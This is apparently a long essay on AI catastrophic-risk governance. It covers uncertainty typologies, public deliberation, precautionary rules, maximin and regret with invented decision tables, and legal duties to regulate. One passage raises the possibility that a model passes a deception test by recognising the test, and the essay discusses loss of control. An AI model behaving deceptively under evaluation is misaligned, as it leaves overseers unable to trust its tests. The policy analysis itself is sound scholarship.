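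The chair's answer reflects a real difficulty. A worry that nobody can specify applies to ordinary crops as well as modified ones, so it gives no reason to treat them differently. Wynne's solution is to look for conditions that make surprises more likely, such as a rush to sell products based on immature science. Where those conditions hold, he thinks regulators should compare the product with other ways of meeting the same need and ask whether its benefits justify the risk of a surprise. A company that rushes to release an AI model much more capable than any before it would fit his description well.

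Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, arranged the types of incomplete knowledge in a grid. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling criticised the habit of reducing every unknown to a measurable risk, and matched each cell of the grid with methods that suit it:

| | People agree on the outcomes | The outcomes are disputed or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **Good basis for probabilities** | **Risk**: risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis, expert consensus | **Ambiguity**: public deliberation, interactive modelling, multicriteria mapping |
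| **Poor basis for probabilities** | **Uncertainty**: scenarios, sensitivity tests, rules based on best or worst outcomes | **Ignorance**: monitoring, reversible steps, flexible commitments, diverse approaches |

One technology can belong in all four cells. For AI, a chatbot's error rate is a risk, the chance of losing control of a future model is an uncertainty, and harms that nobody has thought of fall under ignorance. People may also disagree about whether gradually handing all important decisions to helpful machines would be a disaster, which is an example of ambiguity.

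Ambiguity can affect a decision even when everyone accepts the same probability. The decision table gives waiting a year a value of +6 if the system is controllable. Someone who expects the new system to cure diseases might put that value at +1, because people would die during the delay. Someone who sees little urgency might put it at +9. The first person should prefer to train now whenever *p* is below about 1.5%, and the second only when it is below about 0.17%. If both believe that *p* is 1%, the first should vote to train now and the second to wait, and better forecasting would not resolve their disagreement.

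Stirling's best evidence against single authoritative figures comes from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported a tiny margin of error or none. Yet results differed between studies by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that a politician could have cited them to support almost any ranking of coal, nuclear and wind power. This was one of the most mature fields of risk comparison, with far more data than anyone has on AI catastrophe.

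In multicriteria mapping, each participant chooses the criteria, scores every option under optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, and weights the criteria. The analyst then shows how the rankings differ between participants instead of averaging them. Stirling and colleagues tried this in 1999 on genetically modified crops, with leading science advisers as participants and funding from Unilever. Civil servants told Stirling that such results would be "absolutely no use" to policymakers, but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, liked having the alternatives laid out.

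A minister's approval doesn't show that she made a better decision. Stirling also points to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' disagreements about interest rates. The committee still votes and sets a rate, which is a good answer to the charge that plural advice leads to paralysis. But its members see new inflation figures every month and can correct a mistake at the next meeting, which would not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

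### The four questions at an AI laboratory

If the laboratory in the decision table adopted Jasanoff's approach, it would begin with a written statement of what the new model is for. If the main purpose were to discover drugs, the statement would compare a very capable general model with narrower tools trained on biological data. Medical researchers, patients and people with no stake in the company would help write it. They would be deciding whether the model is worth building at all, so they would consider abandoning the project, an option the table omits, before anyone argued about *p*.

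To find out who is vulnerable, the laboratory would need to identify the services that could not cope if the model failed or worked against its users. Nurses, grid operators and emergency dispatchers would know more about this than the model's developers. A hospital whose staff still practise working on paper can manage without its software for a week, while another hospital with the same software might have to close. The laboratory could refuse to supply a service until that service had a working fallback. Extinction would kill everyone, so asking who is vulnerable to it would not distinguish one group from another. Asking may still be useful, because a hostile system would probably have to act through particular factories, laboratories or networks, and the people who run them know their weak points.

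To address distribution, the laboratory would publish who receives each gain and loss in the table. The 4 units lost by waiting could be investors' profits or patients' lives, which many people would weigh differently. Workers whose jobs the model might replace would have a say, as would people in countries that share the danger but own no part of the company. They could demand conditions, such as cheap access to new drugs, or conclude that no conditions would make the danger acceptable.

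Learning would require developers to write a plan before training starts, recording what they expect to see, which results would make them stop, and which outsiders may examine the evidence. A model that passes a test for deception may be honest, or it may have recognised the test. Staff who have worked towards a launch for months have a motive to prefer the explanation that it is honest, so the plan should give somebody with the opposite motive access to the model and the power to delay the next stage.

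The ozone hole shows why such a plan should also cover the instruments. According to Wynne, NASA's satellites missed the hole because programmers had set the software to treat very large changes in ozone as errors. NASA scientists have said that the software flagged those readings without deleting them, and that they were already checking the data when a British team reported the hole in 1985. Even on their account, an assumption about what was plausible slowed the discovery. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from a century of environmental hazards, include long-term monitoring for early warnings and searching for blind spots.

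These documents could change the options, the values in the table and the list of people who have to consent, but they would not show whether *p* is above or below 0.66%. The learning plan could also improve the estimate of *p* if the developers can learn something relevant from smaller models or minor accidents.

### Scholars of science on claims about extinction

Jasanoff is wary of predictions that AI will kill everyone. In *Is AI friend or foe?*, a 2024 Harvard Gazette podcast, she said that after decades of studying risk she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is". She asked whether people imagined AI seizing nuclear arsenals or gradually displacing the human ability to think. She observed that promoters of AI describe its benefits in detail, while those who warn of extinction hardly explain how it would happen.

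This resembles the London adviser's question, "Which unknowns?", and Jasanoff in particular should be careful about demanding specifics. But saying that a technology may cause extinction is different from saying that it may bring surprises. A person who predicts a particular outcome can fairly be asked how it would happen. If no one can explain this in detail, that is a reason to give the prediction less weight, but not to assume that the technology is safe.

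Jasanoff does not conclude that AI needs less supervision. In the same conversation, she complained that societies invest in accelerators and neglect brakes, and that America began managing nuclear waste long after it began producing it. The computer scientist Martin Wattenberg replied that a safe driver also needs a clear view and a working dashboard. His research includes the internal workings of neural networks, and it could supply some of the specifics that Jasanoff found missing.

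*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies the people who make the predictions. It describes a community that grew out of research on existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The paper traces how the community recruits members and produces knowledge through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student can hear about AI catastrophe in a reading group, get career advice from people who share the concern, and then work at a company where it guides research. Much of the community's money in 2022 came from the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which closed when his exchange collapsed.

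Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes researchers who built their own intellectual world outside universities, and suggests that they gave up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Both accounts show that agreement within the community is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who read the same forums do not form their views independently. But this does not mean the community is wrong, since climate scientists also train one another and attend the same conferences.

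Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic literature in *AI going rogue?*. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and analysed the 81 peer-reviewed papers that remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found calculated probabilities and dates throughout, but almost no discussion of the chips, investment, politics and infrastructure that any future AI would depend on. They argue that numbers give these predictions "an aura of perceived objectivity", and that stories about a sudden loss of control make people feel they have only a short time to act.

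Bareis and colleagues have better evidence about the papers than about readers, whose reactions they did not measure. Their sample also leaves out most of the blog posts and laboratory reports in which people argue about AI risk. They conclude that the predicted futures are "wishful worries" which policymakers need not put first. That goes too far, because a danger can be real even if the arguments for it in the 81 papers are poor.

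They also share a common fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that ordinary readers are not distracted, but it does not settle whether legislators, with limited time, or charities, with limited money, are. Bareis and colleagues note that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" to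 the European Parliament in 2023.

### A critique from within existential-risk research

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk themselves, objected to the field's hidden values. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they called its dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and judged it too flawed and risky to rely on. This approach combines the hope that technology will carry people beyond their present biology, the aim of maximising total well-being, and the belief that effects on the far future matter most. Cremer and Kemp also calculated that the foundation Open Philanthropy had by then given $196 million for work on risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk.

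The revised version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) shows how these values enter the definition of existential risk. It points out that Bostrom's definitions cover any permanent failure to reach humanity's technological potential. They therefore include both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology. Most people would probably not group these together. If a researcher reports the chance of "existential catastrophe", a reader may think of the first and not realize that the figure includes the second.

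Values also affect how much weight a disaster gets. If the laboratory counts all the people who might live in the future, it could multiply both losses in the decision table by a thousand, which would lower the *p* at which the two options tie from 0.66% to about 0.0007%. Deciding to count those people affects the choice as much as revising the probability a thousandfold, but it is a moral decision, and forecasters have no special authority over it.

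Cremer and Kemp infer from surveys that few people share the techno-utopian outlook. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that judges actions by their results. But people who reject consequentialism can still want to prevent the deaths of eight billion people, so the case for preventing extinction does not depend on an unusual philosophy. The critique is stronger against demands for large sacrifices now to make a tiny improvement in the odds of a vast future.

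They propose separating the study of extinction from judgements about what makes it bad, and letting a wider public decide which risks are worth taking. They also warn of "response risk", the chance that measures against one catastrophe make another more likely. But wider participation still excludes people who are not yet born, and a panel of living people may care too little about them.

### What happens when the public takes part

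The regulation of recombinant DNA in the 1970s is a useful comparison because scientists and citizens each deliberated on it. Biologists had learned to combine genetic material from different organisms and feared that they might accidentally create dangerous microbes. They paused some experiments and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, reports that about 150 molecular biologists attended, with a few lawyers and journalists and one bioethicist. The agenda left out biological weapons and gene therapy. The biologists produced workable rules for containing microbes, but they had defined the problem as one that containment could solve.

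In June 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on the same research. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a citizens' review board then met twice a week through the autumn, questioned scientists and held debates on rival safety proposals. The board asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond federal requirements. The city passed an ordinance in February 1977 and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

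The Cambridge case shows that citizens can learn enough about a difficult technology to write rules for it without driving researchers away, but not that the rules prevented a disaster. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than the biologists had feared, so a city with no rules might have done equally well. The laboratories were also within the city's borders, whereas an AI company can train its model elsewhere.

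Exercises on AI have mostly concerned narrower questions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors considered whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation. A general rule that AI must always explain its decisions would have conflicted with their preferences in the two medical cases.

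In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic found an overlap of about half between the resulting principles and its own, and trained a small model on the public's version. That model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's principles, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public therefore influenced an actual system with no obvious loss of ability. But the organisers chose the question, and they asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether anyone should build a much more powerful one.

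Public participation can be fairly quick, though critics often say it is too slow for AI. The English juries took five days, and in 2024 the Belgian government had sixty citizens, chosen by lot, discuss AI over three weekends. Even the eight months in Cambridge would fit within the year of waiting in the decision table. A laboratory that fears a rival may still refuse to wait. Wynne would fairly ask who decided that the race was necessary, but a single laboratory cannot end the race by raising that question.

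The public has no better evidence about AI catastrophe than the experts do. Farm workers knew things about spraying weedkiller that toxicologists did not, but nobody has lived with an AI system that escaped human control. A jury has no special way to discover *p*, but it can decide how bad a year's delay would be, or how much danger people should accept for a given benefit, and these judgements move the tie point in the table. It can also ask the experts why their estimates differ. A jury will do this badly if it hears only one side or mistakes a confident expert for a reliable one.

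Jasanoff concedes that "even timely participation does not necessarily improve decision-making". In 1998, for example, Senator Richard Shelby added a last-minute clause to a spending bill that opened data from publicly funded research to outsiders. His immediate target was Harvard's Six Cities Study, which the Environmental Protection Agency had used to justify strict limits on fine particles in the air. The clause gave opponents of the limits a new way to attack the science, although an independent reanalysis upheld the study's main findings in 2000. A company that wanted to avoid restrictions on AI could use a public inquiry in the same way, by asking for more data each time a decision came near. Jasanoff expects participation built around her four questions to go better, though she describes the questions as pebbles thrown into a pond "with untested force".

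The questions also have no stopping rule. Anyone who dislikes the answer about purpose can propose another framing, and there is always another group whose vulnerability nobody has examined. The Cambridge board finished because the city had threatened to ban the research if the board could not agree on rules that the council would accept, which gave the scientists a reason to compromise. If the experiments could have continued until the board agreed, the scientists could have gained by prolonging the argument. A panel on a new AI model would also need a deadline and a rule, set beforehand, for whether the laboratory may train the model if the panel fails to agree.

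## Precautionary rules and how they turn ignorance into a decision

A panel that cannot agree about a new AI model needs a default, and the precautionary principle is the best-known source of one. The principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has scientifically established the harm. West German officials based environmental policy on an early form of it in the mid-1970s, and many international agreements have since included versions of it. Its supporters disagree about how much protection it requires and how much evidence should trigger it.

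### Three strengths of precaution

The mildest version of the precautionary principle only removes one reason for delay. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, states that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can comply and still do nothing if it has another reason, such as the expense. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) called weak versions like this a truism, though a useful one. He cited a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until they could be sure it was a problem.

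A stronger version of the precautionary principle requires action. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They declared that people should take precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causes remain partly unproven. Governments at Rio had limited the principle to serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures, but the Wingspread group dropped both limits.

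The third and most demanding version, which the Wingspread group also wanted, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. The United Nations had gone further in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, which states that an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects. Taken literally, this would stop anyone from training a new AI model or planting a new variety of wheat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, defenders usually mean something milder, that the developer must show safety to an agreed standard short of certainty. Drug makers already work under such a rule. It gives a company a reason to investigate its own product, whereas a company that may sell anything not yet proved harmful can gain by not investigating.

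The standard of proof is difficult to set. Toxicologists often take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to get a limit for people. AI developers have smaller models in place of laboratory animals, but nobody knows what number to divide by. If a regulator required direct evidence that the chance of catastrophe was below 0.66%, the laboratory in the decision table would need hundreds of trials it cannot run, so the burden of proof would amount to a ban. A regulator who accepted indirect evidence would have to judge how much was enough.

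Some precautionary measures fall between removing an excuse for inaction and banning an activity. Sunstein borrows law professor Richard Stewart's classification, which includes a margin of safety and a duty to use the best available technology. An AI regulator could set a margin of safety by requiring developers to stop well below the capability level at which tests have found danger. It could impose the technology duty by requiring every developer to match the best safeguards in the industry. People who agree on "precaution" can therefore still disagree about whether the laboratory may train its model.

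In a Communication of February 2000, the European Commission tried to limit how officials used the precautionary principle. It told them to begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Any measure they took should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with their treatment of similar risks, and open to revision as evidence came in. They should also examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, though *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the Commission's statement that this judgement "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". The Commission treated prior approval of medicines, pesticides and food additives as one way to shift the burden of proof, but did not make it a general rule. The official European version of precaution is therefore much closer to ordinary cost-benefit thinking than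 its admirers or critics tend to suggest. But it doesn't tell officials how to weigh a likely benefit against a disaster whose probability they don't know.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have two well-known rules for choosing without probabilities. Under maximin, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She has to rank the outcomes, but not say how much worse one is than another. In the decision table, the worst outcome is −1,000 for training now and −400 for waiting, so under maximin the laboratory should wait.

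As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is better, 6 rather than 5. If the better outcome has a 99% chance under both options, the expected values are 6.99 and 14.9, so someone who follows maximin gives up more than half the expected value to avoid a 1% chance of getting 5 instead of 6.

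Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. For each possible state of the world, the decision-maker calculates how far each option falls short of the best result available in that state. This shortfall is the option's regret, and she picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Waiting has a regret of 4 units if the system turns out to be controllable, while training now has a regret of 600 if it doesn't, so the laboratory should again wait. This rule needs more information than maximin, because a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to calculate a shortfall.

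The two rules can conflict, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson showed in 1997 with the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate would cause some harm, valued at −5, to the animals that drink there, and the lake's death is valued at −12. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will save the lake, the lake will recover without it, or the lake will die either way.

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
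|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst outcome is −17 if the lake is treated and −12 if it is left alone, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. The largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it alone, so the minimax regret choice is to treat it. Hansson thought that maximin was the truly precautionary rule, since precaution means avoiding the worst case. But the maximin choice here depends only on the column in which the lake is doomed and treatment is wasted. In AI policy, if one column held a catastrophe that no policy could prevent, a government that followed maximin would choose whatever made that case slightly less bad and ignore the columns in which its choice could save people.

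Steel concludes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that precaution cannot be identical to both rules. Neither rule uses *p*, the probability that the system is uncontrollable, so a laboratory that follows either one will wait even if *p* is one in a billion. A laboratory that goes by expected value will train now whenever *p* is below 0.66%.

### When maximin is reasonable

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered the objection that maximin is too timid by limiting when people should use it. Adapting an argument from John Rawls's theory of justice, he proposed four conditions: nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic. Buying insurance usually meets these conditions, and Gardiner argued that acting on climate change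 does too.

Advanced AI meets the condition about probabilities only if the plausible estimates of *p* fall on both sides of 0.66%. Published estimates range widely, but the laboratory can still do without maximin if every plausible one is above that figure.

The condition about gains is harder to satisfy. Waiting guarantees only −400, and the laboratory would care a great deal about doing better than that, even though training now offers only 4 units more than waiting if all goes well. Gardiner's argument fits abandoning the project more closely, because that guarantees 0, roughly life as it is now. Whether people care little about gains above this level depends on who they are. A healthy person may be content without a much more capable AI, but someone with an incurable disease may not regard the present as an acceptable minimum. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to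 mean that some losses are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Many people would count extinction as such a loss, though most also accept small increases in their own risk of death to go on holiday.

Extinction is unacceptable, but the condition about unacceptable outcomes has to distinguish the options that maximin rejects from the one it recommends. Waiting or abandoning the project may also end in catastrophe if someone else builds the system. If every option has an unacceptable outcome, the condition doesn't favour any of them.

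To decide whether a threat is realistic, people need some standard short of a probability. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking whether a hypothesis is coherent, explains what scientists already know, and has analogies or precedents. Loss of control over AI does reasonably well on this test, since developers already struggle to make systems pursue the intended aims, and a more capable system could do more damage. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The detailed route to extinction is much less clear, as Jasanoff complained. Requiring a threat to be realistic is also in some tension with the condition about probabilities, because anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has in effect judged it very unlikely. Gardiner's conditions require people to know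 too little to calculate probabilities but enough to discard fantasies. That state of knowledge is common but vaguely defined, and the argument about AI is largely about borderline cases.

Steel instead objects that Gardiner's core case gives little guidance for hard decisions, where precautions require large sacrifices or may fail. On his reading, the core case involves a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to avert the catastrophe, so almost any sensible rule would recommend it. The decision table describes a harder case, since waiting might not avert the catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also rejects Gardiner's proposal, and argues that a varied set of practices from navigation captures people's intuitions about precaution better than any single principle.

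Aversion to risk may be a better reason to concentrate on the worst case than missing probabilities. Sunstein describes a choice between a sure loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's expected loss is only $19.80, but most people prefer to lose the $20. They know the exact probability and still give extra weight to the bad outcome. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls this attitude risk-avoidance and defends it as a better foundation for precaution than a lack of sharp probabilities. Risk-avoidance can also support giving worse scenarios more weight, but not all of it. A laboratory that reasoned this way would still consider how large *p* was, but it would wait at values of *p* somewhat below 0.66%.

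### Sunstein's objection and a third column

Sunstein mainly attacks the strong precautionary principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever an activity carries a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He allows that the risk must pass a low threshold of plausibility. He objects that regulation carries such risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating, as well as everything in between.

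A government that requires long drug trials protects patients from dangerous medicines, but other patients die while they wait for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle helpful in such cases only because they look at one danger and overlook the other. He says this happens because people mind losses more than missed gains, notice risks that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, trust nature too much and forget the wider effects of regulation. In AI policy, people who fear an uncontrollable system and people who fear a foreign rival can each sincerely call their own policy the cautious one.

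Suppose we add a third column to the decision table for a state in which a less careful rival builds its system first. The loss is 200 if the laboratory has trained its own system by then, because it can use that system to limit the damage, and 1,000 if it has waited. These numbers, like the others, are invented.

| | Controllable | Not controllable | Less careful rival builds first |
|---|---|---|---|
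| Train now | +10 | −1,000 | −200 |
| Wait a year | +6 | −400 | −1,000 |
| Regret of training now | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Regret of waiting | 4 | 0 | 800 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin ends in a tie. A common tie-break compares the second-worst outcomes, −200 for training now and −400 for waiting, and so favours training now. Minimax regret also favours it, because the largest regret is 600 for training now and 800 for waiting. The advice has changed because somebody thought of a rival, although nobody has learned anything about whether the system is controllable.

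The tie also shows that a small change in a made-up number can reverse maximin's choice. If the loss from waiting in the third column were 999, maximin would favour waiting, and if it were 1,001, it would favour training now. The probability that the rival gets there first doesn't affect the choice under either rule. Expected value changes more gradually. If the chance that the system is not controllable is 10%, waiting remains better until the chance of the third state exceeds about 7%.

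Adding an option can disrupt the ranking as much as adding a state. Suppose the laboratory can also abandon the project, which yields 0 in the first two states and −1,000 if the rival builds first. The best available outcome for an uncontrollable system becomes 0, which raises the largest regret of training now from 600 to 1,000. Waiting and abandoning both have a largest regret of 800. Training now was the better of the original two options but becomes the worst of the three, although the outcomes of training and waiting have not changed.

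Whoever controls the list can therefore control the answer without lying about any number. An AI company that wants to go ahead can add a column for an enemy government, and a campaigner who wants to stop it can add one for a system that tortures its makers. The usual defence is to leave out far-fetched states, but Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that classical theory offers no guidance on which states to exclude. They propose giving each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to one. The laboratory would multiply each regret by its state's weight. If the first two columns have full weight, waiting is again the better choice whenever the rival's column has a weight below 0.75.

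The same method works badly with maximin. If every outcome is a gain, giving a state zero weight reduces all its outcomes to 0, which is lower than any real gain, so a state that nobody thinks possible becomes the worst case for every option. Weighted regret avoids this fault, but the laboratory would still have to choose the weights, and a weight of 0.7 for a rival would be about as easy to dispute as a probability.

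### Replies to the objection

Some defenders of precaution think that Sunstein attacked a version hardly anyone holds, because most versions apply only to serious harm and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This is a fair reply. A regulator who compares the −400 and the −1,000 in the original table isn't paralysed, even though both are disasters. But the reply works only when one danger is clearly worse, which isn't the case in the three-column table.

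A formal version of the charge has been harder to answer. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that any serious precautionary rule is inconsistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice, such as allowing some trade-off between the chance of a fatal outcome and the quality of the other outcomes. His critics replied that he had assumed people can compare outcomes and at least roughly judge their likelihoods, which they can't do when they need precaution. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* generalises his results to cases where they can do neither, so defenders of precaution can no longer rely on that reply.

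Sunstein later accepted a limited form of precaution. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In such cases, he wrote, regulators "might well do best to follow maximin" and remove the worst of the worst-case scenarios. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he added a separate principle for irreversible harm, under which regulators who lack information should pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later. Druzin and colleagues make good use of this change, because opponents of AI regulation often cite Sunstein's earlier criticism. Under the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, the laboratory should clearly wait in the two-column table. The principle gives no answer in the three-column table, where every option could lead to an equally large catastrophe. Sunstein narrowed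 precaution to the cases that matter most, but his own objection still applies to them if the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

To address that possibility, Steel starts from a general ban on letting uncertainty justify inaction against serious threats. Each application must then specify a harm, a level of evidence, and a precaution to take when the evidence reaches that level. Together, these must satisfy proportionality, which Steel defines as consistency plus efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the rule that justifies it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions.

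One precautionary rule is "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity could cause extinction, ban it". If there is equally good evidence that a ban in one country would let a careless foreign developer cause extinction, the rule recommends both for and against the national ban, so it cannot justify one. Adding a minimum standard of evidence doesn't help if both dangers meet it. Supporters of precaution would have to look for another measure, such as compulsory testing and a shared right of inspection for all the leading developers. If no comparable evidence links inspections to extinction, the rule can consistently recommend the measure, and supporters can then look for its cheapest form. Steel uses this consistency test to argue that precaution could not have justified invading Iraq in 2003 if no version of the principle could consistently recommend it.

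This reply is the most useful because it turns an apparent paradox into a way of discarding bad precautions. It also pushes regulators towards measures that don't exchange one catastrophe for another. But somebody still has to think of the danger on the other side and judge whether the evidence for it is equally good. For example, an official who had never considered the foreign developer would find the national ban consistent.

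Another argument for precaution concerns dangers that nobody has thought of. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whom Dominitz and Manski quote, compare an option whose consequences people understand well with one that depends heavily on unknown unknowns. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the second option look better than it is. Dominitz and Manski represent this with an extra column for "none of the above". Nobody can fill in its outcomes, but a decision-maker may be able to say how much worse one option could be than another. Suppose that, in this column, training now could be up to 900 units worse than waiting but never better. If the column gets full weight, the largest regret of training now rises to 900, compared with 800 for waiting, so the laboratory should wait instead. At half weight, training would have to be more than 1,600 units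 worse to change the decision.

Whether surprises favour waiting is an empirical question. Training a system unlike any before it seems more likely to produce unheard-of trouble than another year with existing systems, which people have at least observed. But the rival's system would also arrive during that year, and if it is just as new, the laboratory cannot treat waiting as the familiar option. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger when all developers pause than when one laboratory pauses alone.

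### Putting the bad forecast first

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a moral argument for precaution before most of these rules existed. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he proposed a "heuristics of fear", under which people should give a prophecy of doom more weight than a prophecy of bliss. He reasoned partly that people discover what they value by imagining its loss, much as they think about health mainly when they are ill. He also observed that evolution proceeds in small steps and can tolerate many mistakes, whereas modern technology proceeds in a few enormous steps and develops a momentum that makes it hard to turn back.

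Jonas's central argument was that nobody has the right to bet the existence of humanity, which includes people not yet born. A gambler may bet his own money, and perhaps in an emergency a little of someone else's, but the existence of humanity doesn't belong to any one person. Jonas also thought that humanity can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He therefore allowed people to risk everything to prevent the loss of everything, but not to achieve an improvement. By this reasoning, a laboratory that raced to build a superhuman AI in order to cure diseases would be acting wrongly, while one that raced to stop a rival from destroying the world might not be. The distinction is a good one, but it would be hard to enforce, since any laboratory that wanted the benefits could claim it was trying to prevent a catastrophe.

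Some critics object that giving pessimistic evidence extra weight distorts people's picture of the world and will eventually do more harm than good. A common reply distinguishes science from regulation. Scientists try mainly to avoid asserting a connection that doesn't exist, because a false result misleads everyone who builds on it. A regulator may prefer a false alarm to a missed danger, as a computer user may prefer antivirus software that sometimes blocks a harmless program. The laboratory can follow this advice by keeping *p* at its best estimate and demanding a wider margin before it goes ahead, since inflating *p* as well would count the same concern twice.

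The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought that precautionary rules addressed the wrong problem. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), which argues for what he calls enlightened doomsaying, he held that people usually know enough about coming disasters but do not believe what they know. He cited the philosopher Henri Bergson, who had considered war with Germany both probable and impossible until it broke out in 1914, and was then surprised at how ordinary it felt. If a catastrophe seems unreal until it happens, a more accurate probability estimate will not move anyone to prevent it.

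Dupuy's remedy is to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and to act so that it does not occur. He retells the philosopher Günther Anders's parable in which Noah, tired of warning people about a flood, goes out dressed in mourning. When passers-by ask who has died, he says that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that Noah's story will turn out to be false.

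The difficulty is that a disaster people can prevent was never certain. Dupuy tried to solve it by leaving the fixed future slightly indeterminate, so that the catastrophe is destined but might still not happen. He compared this with nuclear deterrence, which he thought worked because the leaders on both sides regarded destruction as a fate they had so far escaped. A reader can reject this strange metaphysics and still accept his psychological point. Someone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may go back to work, but probably wouldn't if she could picture when and how it would happen.

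As guidance on AI policy, however, enlightened doomsaying has the same weakness as Ewald's advice to imagine a hidden demon. Dupuy can explain why people fail to act on a danger they already accept, but he has no method for deciding whether to treat an uncontrollable system or a rival's victory as certain. Repeated public warnings of this kind also become less persuasive, because listeners cannot easily tell a disaster that people averted from one that was never going to happen.

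### The argument that states must regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI as a precaution against possible extinction, and that it does not allow them to wait for scientists to agree on how large the risk is.

They first try to show that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. It appears in treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, biodiversity and the seas, and courts and trade agreements have extended it from the environment to public health. They then argue that a threat of extinction plainly counts as serious and irreversible. They compare AI with climate change in the early 1990s, when a representative of small island states told negotiators that "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

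Two rulings support the further claim that precaution is compulsory as well as permissible. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to the duty of due diligence, which applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights relied on precaution in finding that Romania had violated residents' rights by failing to assess industrial dangers properly or to inform the public. Druzin and colleagues also connect precaution to the right to life. Human rights law binds states and not companies, so a state has to protect its people by regulating the companies. Human rights courts already hear complaints, and it would be hard to find another international court with the power to rule on AI and extinction.

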